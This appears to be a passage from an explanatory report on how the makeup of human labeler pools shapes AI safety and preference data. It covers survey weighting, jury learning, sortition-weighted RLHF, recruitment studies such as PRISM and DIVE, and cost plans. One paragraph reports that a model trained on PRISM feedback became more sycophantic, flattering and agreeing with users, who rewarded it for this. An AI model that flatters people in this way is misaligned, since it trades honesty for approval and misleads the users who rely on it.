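where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on label $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of the person who gave it. Doubling a label's weight has the same effect as adding a second copy. Copying works with any training software, but only in whole numbers. The raked weights above would round to 1, 1, 1 and 2, giving younger men about 1.6 times the influence they should have. Multiplying all the weights by a constant before rounding reduces this error but makes the dataset larger. In principle, developers could weight robot demonstrations in the same way when a robot learns by direct imitation.

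The weighting has to happen before anyone reduces the labels to a majority verdict, because that step discards the minority's labels.

Developers should also weight the labels they use for testing. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, 2026) notes that people who train models on health surveys often ignore the surveys' weights, and recommends using them in training, validation and evaluation. If the test labels are unweighted, a correct model can look wrong. In the cost-model example, a corrected model would predict 0.54 for an output flagged in only 38% of the unweighted test labels, and would appear to be off by 16 points.

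### Testing the correction on simulated labelers

Eckman and colleagues tested copying in the same simulation that they used to show how unbalanced pools affect a model. They call the method Population-Aligned Instance Replication, or PAIR. In one of their unbalanced pools, each tweet had six labels from type A, who were less likely to flag it, and three from type B, who were more likely to. The population was evenly split, so the weights were

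$$w_A = \frac{0.5}{2/3} = 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad w_B = \frac{0.5}{1/3} = 1.5 .$$

Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researchers copied each type B label once. Every tweet then had 12 labels, six from each type, though three of the type B labels were duplicates.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,000 of the 3,000 tweets, used 500 to tune the training and tested on the other 500. They trained each version five times and averaged the results. For offensive language, copying brought the model's calibration back to about what it was with a representative pool, however far apart the two types were. As before, yes-or-no accuracy (F1) was about the same for every pool.

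Copying didn't clearly help with hate speech, which accounted for about 17% of the original labels. For some of the group differences tested, even the representative pool produced worse calibration than the unbalanced ones. Eckman and colleagues suspect that there were too few positive labels for the pool's makeup to have a clear effect. But on ambiguous tweets, which 40% to 60% of the original labelers had flagged, the corrected and representative pools showed signs of doing better than the unbalanced ones in both calibration and F1.

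The researchers simulated the two types instead of using real demographic groups, so type was the only systematic difference between labelers, and the weights targeted exactly that. A developer with real labelers might weight by age when the disagreement comes from politics. The experiment is good evidence that copying labels can repair a known imbalance, but it can't show that weighting by age, sex or country would. The researchers also generated each dataset only once, so some of the instability in the hate speech results may be chance.

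### How many people the weights leave

Large weights make a result depend on fewer people. The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted people would give an equally precise average, assuming that the weights are unrelated to the answers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the PAIR example, six of the nine labels per tweet have a weight of 1 and three have a weight of 2. The effective size is $12^2/18$, or 8, so the correction loses the equivalent of only one label. A pool of 100 people that is 80% group A, weighted to match a population that is 40% group A, has an effective size of 50.

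A more lopsided pool loses much more. Suppose 97 of 100 labelers belong to one group and three to the other, and the target population is evenly split. The weights are about 0.52 and 16.7, and the effective size is

$$\frac{100^2}{97 \times 0.52^2 + 3 \times 16.7^2} \approx 12 .$$

Each of the three people in the smaller group now counts as much as 32 people in the larger group, and they may not be typical. If 70% of their group would object to an output, there is a 22% chance that at most one of the three would. *Trimming*, or capping the largest weights, makes the correction less noisy but also less complete. A cap of 5 raises the effective size to about 42, but the smaller group then has 23% of the total weight instead of 50%.

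The calculation should count people, not labels, because having the same three people label more conversations doesn't make their group any larger.

Groups this small are common in real safety datasets. Saakyan and colleagues report that PRISM has 12 Middle Eastern labelers out of 1,303, CREHate has seven out of 1,039 and NLPositionality has two out of 505. If a developer weighted PRISM to a population that was 5% Middle Eastern, the whole pool would keep an effective size of about 1,100, but all the Middle Eastern judgments would still come from 12 people.

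If a group is missing from the pool altogether, no weight can be calculated for it because its share is zero. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey of North America that reaches only people in the United States. More information about those respondents is unlikely to make them represent Canadians, so the only remedy is to recruit Canadians.

### Weighting 6,174 South Koreans

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *KorNAT*, weighted the survey answers of real people on a large scale. They surveyed 6,174 South Korean adults on 4,000 questions about social issues, such as whether a drunk driver's illness justifies a shorter sentence. Each question received about 219 answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then tested language models on the same questions, scoring each model's answer by the share of people who had chosen the same option. The weights therefore affected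 how models were tested, not how they were trained.

Lee and colleagues calculated separate weights for age and sex, education, region and income, then multiplied them together. This gives the right totals only if the traits are unrelated. People with more education tend to earn more, for example, so correcting for one trait partly corrects for the other, and multiplying the two weights can overshoot. Raking would have rechecked the totals after each adjustment.

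Some of the weights were very large. Only 58 participants, or 0.9%, had incomes above 100 million won (roughly $75,000), compared with 17.8% of the population, so each received an income weight of 19.40. The 34 participants with only an elementary school education received a weight of 22.74, which implies that the group makes up about 12.5% of the population. But a table elsewhere in the paper lists the group's share as 2.3%, which would make the weight about 4, so a different population figure can change a group's influence fivefold.

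The income weights alone reduce the effective sample from 6,174 people to about 1,270. If the people answering each question had the same mix of incomes as the full sample, its 219 answers would be about as precise as 45 unweighted ones, and about two people would represent the richest 17.8% of the country. Lee and colleagues' average margin of error would grow from 5.5 percentage points to about 12.

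The weights barely changed the models' scores, with none of the seven moving by more than 0.004 on the main measure. The highest score any model could have achieved rose from 0.421 to 0.450, which means the public's answers looked more concentrated on a single option. This may reflect real opinion, but a smaller effective sample would tend to produce the same increase by chance, since a small group is more likely to agree than a large one.

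### Choosing a jury after training

Reweighting sets the makeup of the pool before training. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the user choose it each time the model makes a prediction. The system learns to predict how each labeler would rate a new comment. The user describes a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It can also show how often the juries reached different verdicts, and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the decision.

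Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given the labelers' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard model also had a much larger average error for Black labelers (1.12) than for Asian labelers (0.83). Jury learning nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

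The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analyzed the juries that 16 of them designed. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment shows that a jury's composition can affect the outcome, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and it leaves open who should choose the jury. Most moderators gave extra seats to groups that the comments targeted, which is reasonable but doesn't make a jury representative of any particular population.

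Jury learning can't supply missing people either. The interface blocks groups with too few labelers and prompts the user to collect more data. The method also needs a record of each labeler's judgments (at least 20 in this dataset), and the votes are only predictions of what those labelers would say.

### Weights in preference training

Published attempts to use demographic weights in preference training are rare. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) come closest in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people in PRISM. Their method comes from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery while matching the population on several traits. They used software to find panels of 145 people that roughly matched American adults on seven traits, including religion and marital status. The software then set the odds of a lottery among those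 panels so that the people least likely to be chosen had as high a chance as possible.

In one version, everyone's comparisons count, and each person's weight is $\pi_i$, the probability that the lottery would select them:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i \pi_i} \sum_i \pi_i \, \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij} .$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the model's error on person $i$'s comparison $j$. Dividing by $N_i$, the number of comparisons that person made, keeps prolific labelers from having extra influence. In the other version, the researchers drew a single panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 comparisons.

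The researchers trained copies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then ranked the copies' answers to 3,000 questions according to 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The weighted copy beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval, 50.6% to 53.4%). The copy trained on the panel beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

The weights therefore had a small effect, and representativeness does not easily explain the panel's larger advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, training on a panel has the same objective as training with the weights. The panel they drew may have produced better results by chance. Training also went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times, but only twice through the full dataset. The panel still did better when the researchers shortened its training to about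 12 passes, but that is still many more than two, so repetition could be part of the explanation. Training another copy in the same way on comparisons from 145 people chosen at random would help to settle this.

The panel also matched Americans only on the chosen traits. Just 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's American sample, and 27 were in the British one. If culture affects people's judgments in ways that age, religion and the other traits don't capture, a panel matched on these traits could still misrepresent American views.

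Sana and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. No published cost model appears to use demographic weights. Elle used survey weights, where available, to measure whose opinions reward models match, but not to train them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, estimate from the comparisons themselves how many evaluators hold each set of preferences, then train a model to reflect those shares. This keeps the majority from deciding everything, but a skewed pool would remain skewed because the shares are those of the evaluators. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) is closer to jury learning. It gives each labeler a personal reward model, built as a mixture of a few shared ones, and treats these models as potential jurors.

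Adding weights to a cost model should be technically simple. In Safe RLHF, for example, a developer could multiply the error on each safe or unsafe label by the weight assigned to the labeler who gave it. But the developer would have to know which groups each labeler belongs to, and few public datasets record that.

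## Correcting the pool by recruiting different people

A developer who finds that a group is missing from the pool, or has only a few members, has to recruit people from that group, much as Objectways pays Americans to film their housework for American clients. But a more varied pool affects users only once somebody trains a model on its judgments or changes a rule because of them.

### Six attempts

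*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of chatbots' replies by people around the world. *Whose View of Safety?* describes the DIVE image ratings, which came from 30 demographic groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey for Meta of people in five countries and the release of a separate dataset of preferences, Community Alignment. *STELA* (Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reports discussions of chatbots' answers with communities that developers seldom consult. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model on principles from the public. *Collective Alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compares public opinion with the Model Spec, the rules OpenAI publishes for its models' behavior.

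| Project | People | How they took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Rated replies in their own conversations | No model at first; a later experiment trained one |
| DIVE | 637, living in the UK or US | Rated harm in 1,000 images | Nothing; the project measured differences |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Chose between four answers | No model trained on the survey; the results shaped a new dataset |
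| STELA | Four underrepresented groups in the US | Discussed chatbots' answers | Nothing; the project collected norms |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed and voted on rules | A model trained on the rules |
| OpenAI's survey | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Judged how models should behave | Parts of the Model Spec |

### Projects that measured differences

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States through Prolific, matching each sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 33 smaller studies for other countries, so that places with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate the sample. The British and American samples still make up 40% of the total. All participants had to speak English, and they are disproportionately White, Western and educated.

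The researchers used the ratings to simulate different groups choosing a chatbot. They drew groups of participants at random, found the chatbot each group rated highest, and calculated how well it suited other people. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose one that the wider population disliked. In the American sample, groups of 100 White people chose chatbots that suited the population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative groups of 100. But non-White people were worse off with the White groups' choices, which a developer who checked only average satisfaction would have missed.

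DIVE has more raters per item. It recruited 23 to 25 people for every combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities, and gave each person about 50 images. To estimate what a narrower pool would miss, it drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, the group would usually flag 24 to 28 of the 450 bias-related images that the other raters would usually pass.

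The 100 repetitions may make these counts look more certain than they are. Each image had about 32 ratings, only six or seven from each ethnic group, so every draw of five reused mostly the same people. A different set of Black raters might have flagged other images.

Bergman and colleagues' discussions also let participants object that a rule was wrong, which is hard for a rater who sees only the finished rule and a list of answers. But a few discussion groups can't show how common an opinion is in a community, and Kirk and colleagues point out that people may reach different conclusions together than they would alone.

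### Different people need different answers to choose from

As with the answers about immigration, even a varied pool can't express preferences that none of the available answers reflect. Zhang and colleagues hired the polling company YouGov to survey nationally representative samples in five countries. Participants read everyday requests, such as a question about travel, and chose between four answers. For most requests, the researchers had selected two answers to represent opposite values, such as religious and secular ones, and a third as a balance between them. In every country, people's choices varied widely.

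The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers almost always leaned toward secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included at least one that expressed traditional values, so a labeler who wanted such an answer would usually have had none to choose.

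Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers simply by telling a model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then tried four common methods of steering models toward each kind of value. None worked well with ordinary sets of answers, including those from PRISM, but all four worked better with the more varied sets. Varied answers from one model were more useful for this steering than ordinary answers from all 21 models.

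Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons collected this way from people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets, so other researchers can compare how different groups judged the same material. One remaining weakness is that a language model writes the "traditional" answer, which may differ from what a religious person would write.

### Training on the new input

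Two years after PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *PRISM-X* whether its feedback improved a model. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the pooled feedback, then invited the original participants back. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, talked to four versions of the model without knowing which was which. They preferred the first reply from the version trained on the pooled feedback 28.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the standard version. After longer conversations, they rated the pooled-feedback version 4.3 points higher than the standard one on a 100-point scale.

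Much of this advantage came from length. The trained version's first replies averaged 355 characters and the standard version's 306, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The extra 49 characters would therefore multiply the odds by about

$$1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25,$$

not far from the measured advantage of 1.31. Training on PRISM feedback also made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants rewarded that too. A pool drawn from 75 countries can evidently teach a model to flatter people.

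The experiment also can't show what diversity contributed, because the standard version had no extra training. A fairer comparison would train another copy on the same number of choices from a narrower group, such as Americans under 35. The judges had also supplied some of the training data, so people outside PRISM might have reacted differently. The result does count against the worry that pooling contradictory preferences makes a model worse for everyone. A version that adapted to each participant did only slightly better than the pooled one.

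*Collective Constitutional AI* comes closer to isolating the effect of public input, because it compares a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's own. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The project changed who wrote the rules, but a language model still applied them.

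Researchers also had considerable influence over those rules. According to *C3AI* (2025), they selected guidelines based on the public's votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand. *C3AI* also notes that nobody had yet examined how closely models trained this way follow any particular principle, so it's hard to say which public rule reduced the bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 50 of the 1,000 votes. Requiring some support from each group, as well as an overall majority, would better protect such a group.

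OpenAI reported in August 2025 that participants in its survey mostly agreed with the Model Spec, its published rules, and that it had revised the document in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on. Establishing whether ChatGPT's behavior also changed would require comparing models from before and after the revision.

### A recruitment plan with numbers

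Suppose a developer with users all over the world has 10,000 chatbot replies to label. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. The developer recruits by the four quadrants, three age groups and two genders, which makes 24 groups. Ethnic categories differ too much between countries to use everywhere, so the developer records ethnicity without setting quotas for it. The developer should recruit from several countries in each quadrant, because a single quadrant can combine societies as different as Confucian Asia and Orthodox Europe.

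The next choice is the minimum number of labels per quadrant for each reply. Saakyan and colleagues accepted three. If 70% of a quadrant would object to a reply, however, a majority vote of three members will pass it 22% of the time. With six members, and a tie counted as an objection, the figure drops to 7%. The cost of this caution is that a reply only 30% of the quadrant would object to gets flagged 26% of the time. Six is also convenient because it allows one person from each combination of age and gender. The total is

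$$10{,}000 \text{ replies} \times 4 \text{ quadrants} \times 6 \text{ labels} = 240{,}000 \text{ labels}.$$

If everyone labels 100 replies, the developer needs 2,400 people, or 100 per group. If a fifth usually drop out or fail attention checks, it should recruit 3,000. DIVE paid $22.50 for labeling about 50 images, or about 45 cents each. At that rate, the labels would cost $108,000 before platform fees, compared with $13,500 for the usual three labels per reply.

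Equal quadrants are good for comparing groups, but the target population is unlikely to divide equally. If the quadrants made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of it, weighting the labels to match would modestly reduce the effective sample size, from 2,400 to 2,000.

### Language models as stand-ins

The cheapest way to get the missing labels would be to have a language model imitate the missing people. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on items from three safety datasets. They trained two small models on the quadrants' verdicts and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to judge as someone from each quadrant would. The models did better than a rule that called everything unsafe on two of the datasets, but not consistently on D3, the only one with labelers from all four quadrants. Larger models might do better, but a developer would need real labels from each quadrant to find out.

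Telling a model which demographic group to imitate can make it less accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings matched the ratings of real groups. When given no demographic description, the models generally matched White and college-educated people best.

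The researchers then added descriptions such as "Black" or "woman". In models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers normally use as judges, this slightly improved the match with White people and men but worsened it with Black people, Asian people and women. The largest drops were for offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black people and by 0.087 for Black women.

The models exaggerated real differences and invented others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black participants rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average participant did, but the description "Black" raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the description "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models responded no better to the descriptions.

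Models without instruction training did improve for every group, so the harm isn't inevitable. Each text also had only about six human labels, and a group might contribute only one of them. But the averages cover thousands of texts, and the pattern remained when Occhipinti and colleagues used a simpler measure of accuracy.

*PRISM-X* gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, description of their own values, and conversations, then asked it to rank the four chatbots as that person had. Overall, the simulated rankings came close to the real ones, but GPT-4o picked an individual's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o also held the conversations itself, its accuracy fell to 32%, and it favored whichever chatbot came first in its instructions.

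Simulated participants also tended to avoid subjects that real people raised, such as abortion and immigration. A developer who used simulated participants to find out where cultures disagree might therefore miss some of the most divisive subjects.

### Sending only contested items to the full pool

A developer can save money by using the full pool only where people are likely to disagree. The simplest way is to collect two labels per quadrant first. If all eight agree, the developer stops. Otherwise, it collects the other 16.

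To see how well this works, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 replies are contested, in line with the earlier estimate that about 10% of items are unsafe to only one quadrant. For each of these, 70% of one quadrant objects and 10% of each of the others does. On the remaining 9,000 replies, 98% of people give the same answer. A contested reply gets eight "safe" labels with probability

$$0.3^2 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.05,$$

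so about 950 of the 1,000 go to the full pool, along with about 1,340 uncontested ones. The total falls to about 117,000 labels. With each person labeling about 50 replies instead of 100, the developer can keep all 2,400 people.

A language model could make the first selection instead. Saakyan and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on D3 to distinguish items that only one quadrant considered unsafe from items that every quadrant considered safe. Its F1 score was 0.72. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 0.67, because half of the test items were culturally sensitive.

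Various error rates can produce an F1 of 0.72. Suppose the filter catches 72% of contested replies and wrongly flags 28% of the others. It would then send 3,240 replies to the full pool, and the developer could collect the usual three labels for each of the rest. The table compares the plans, counting a contested reply as missed if the developer never learns the objecting quadrant's verdict.

| Plan | Labels | Pay at 45 cents | Contested replies missed |
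|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool for everything | 240,000 | $108,000 | About 70 |
| Eight labels first | 117,000 | $53,000 | About 100 |
| Model filter first | 98,000 | $44,000 | About 330 |

The filter saves a little more money than the eight labels but misses over three times as many contested replies. It also needs training examples. Saakyan and colleagues used 485 culturally sensitive items in all. If 10% of replies were sensitive, a developer would have to send nearly 5,000 to the full pool to find that many. Filters trained on D3 also failed to identify such items in two other datasets, so a developer can't rely on a filter trained on someone else's data. A model filter therefore makes more sense for millions of replies than for 10,000, and even then the developer should send a random sample of the unflagged replies to the full pool.

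### How recruitment goes wrong

Online panels reach people who have a device, a good connection and free time. Requiring English narrows the pool further, because in many countries fluent English is a sign of long schooling. PRISM's participants from such countries may have more in common with educated Londoners than with their neighbors. Translation helps, and Zhang and colleagues offered their survey in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Even a sample matched on age, gender, education and region can consist of people who are unusually willing to respond, as those who answered the *Literary Digest* poll were. Reaching other people takes local partners, interviews by phone or in person, and a larger budget.

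Written instructions can erase the differences that a developer paid to find, as with the BeaverTails rule about encouraging people to join protests. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by giving PRISM's participants no guidelines about what makes a good reply, but participants then interpreted the task in more varied ways. A developer can ask labelers both whether a reply breaks the written rule and whether they find it acceptable.

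Quotas give people a reason to lie about who they are. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth to nationality partly because workers with several nationalities may report whichever one pays best. The problem is worst for small groups. If 100 of a platform's 10,000 workers belong to a group, and just 2% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to, impostors will outnumber real members 198 to 100. Developers can reduce the risk by using answers that workers gave before the study existed and not announcing which groups they need.

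Quotas can also lead to tokenism, where a developer recruits a few members of a group and treats their answers as the group's opinion. Adding more categories makes this more likely because, as Wu and Bodhwani warn, it leaves fewer people in each group and encourages unsupported assumptions about the group's members. Requiring a minimum number of people per group helps with the statistics, but it doesn't help if nobody at the company has to respond when most of a group objects to a rule.

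### The case for a small trained pool

Some developers would rather have a few well-trained labelers apply one explicit policy. Users can read and dispute the policy, and the company is clearly responsible for it. Training makes the labels more consistent, and a small permanent team is easier to support through distressing work than thousands of temporary workers.

A broader pool can also be more tolerant of prejudice. One comment in the CREHate dataset praised Uganda for "Fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 labelers from the secular, self-expression quadrant considered it hateful, but only one of five from the secular, survival quadrant did. Samples this small are weak evidence about either quadrant. Still, a company that wants to protect gay users everywhere has good reason to write that protection into its policy instead of leaving it to a vote among labelers.

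The main reply is that the backgrounds of the people who write a policy affect what it covers. In DIVE, the policy raters and two automatic safety classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias-related images. The wider pool disagreed with the policy raters most in this category. The company would not have learned of these objections from its trained labelers alone, though the disagreement doesn't prove the wider pool right.

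A company can keep the small pool and use a larger one to check it. Sending a random 500 replies to all 24 groups would take 12,000 labels and cost about $5,400 at DIVE's rate. If 10% of replies are contested, the check should find about 50, which the policy's writers could then discuss with people from the quadrant that objected.
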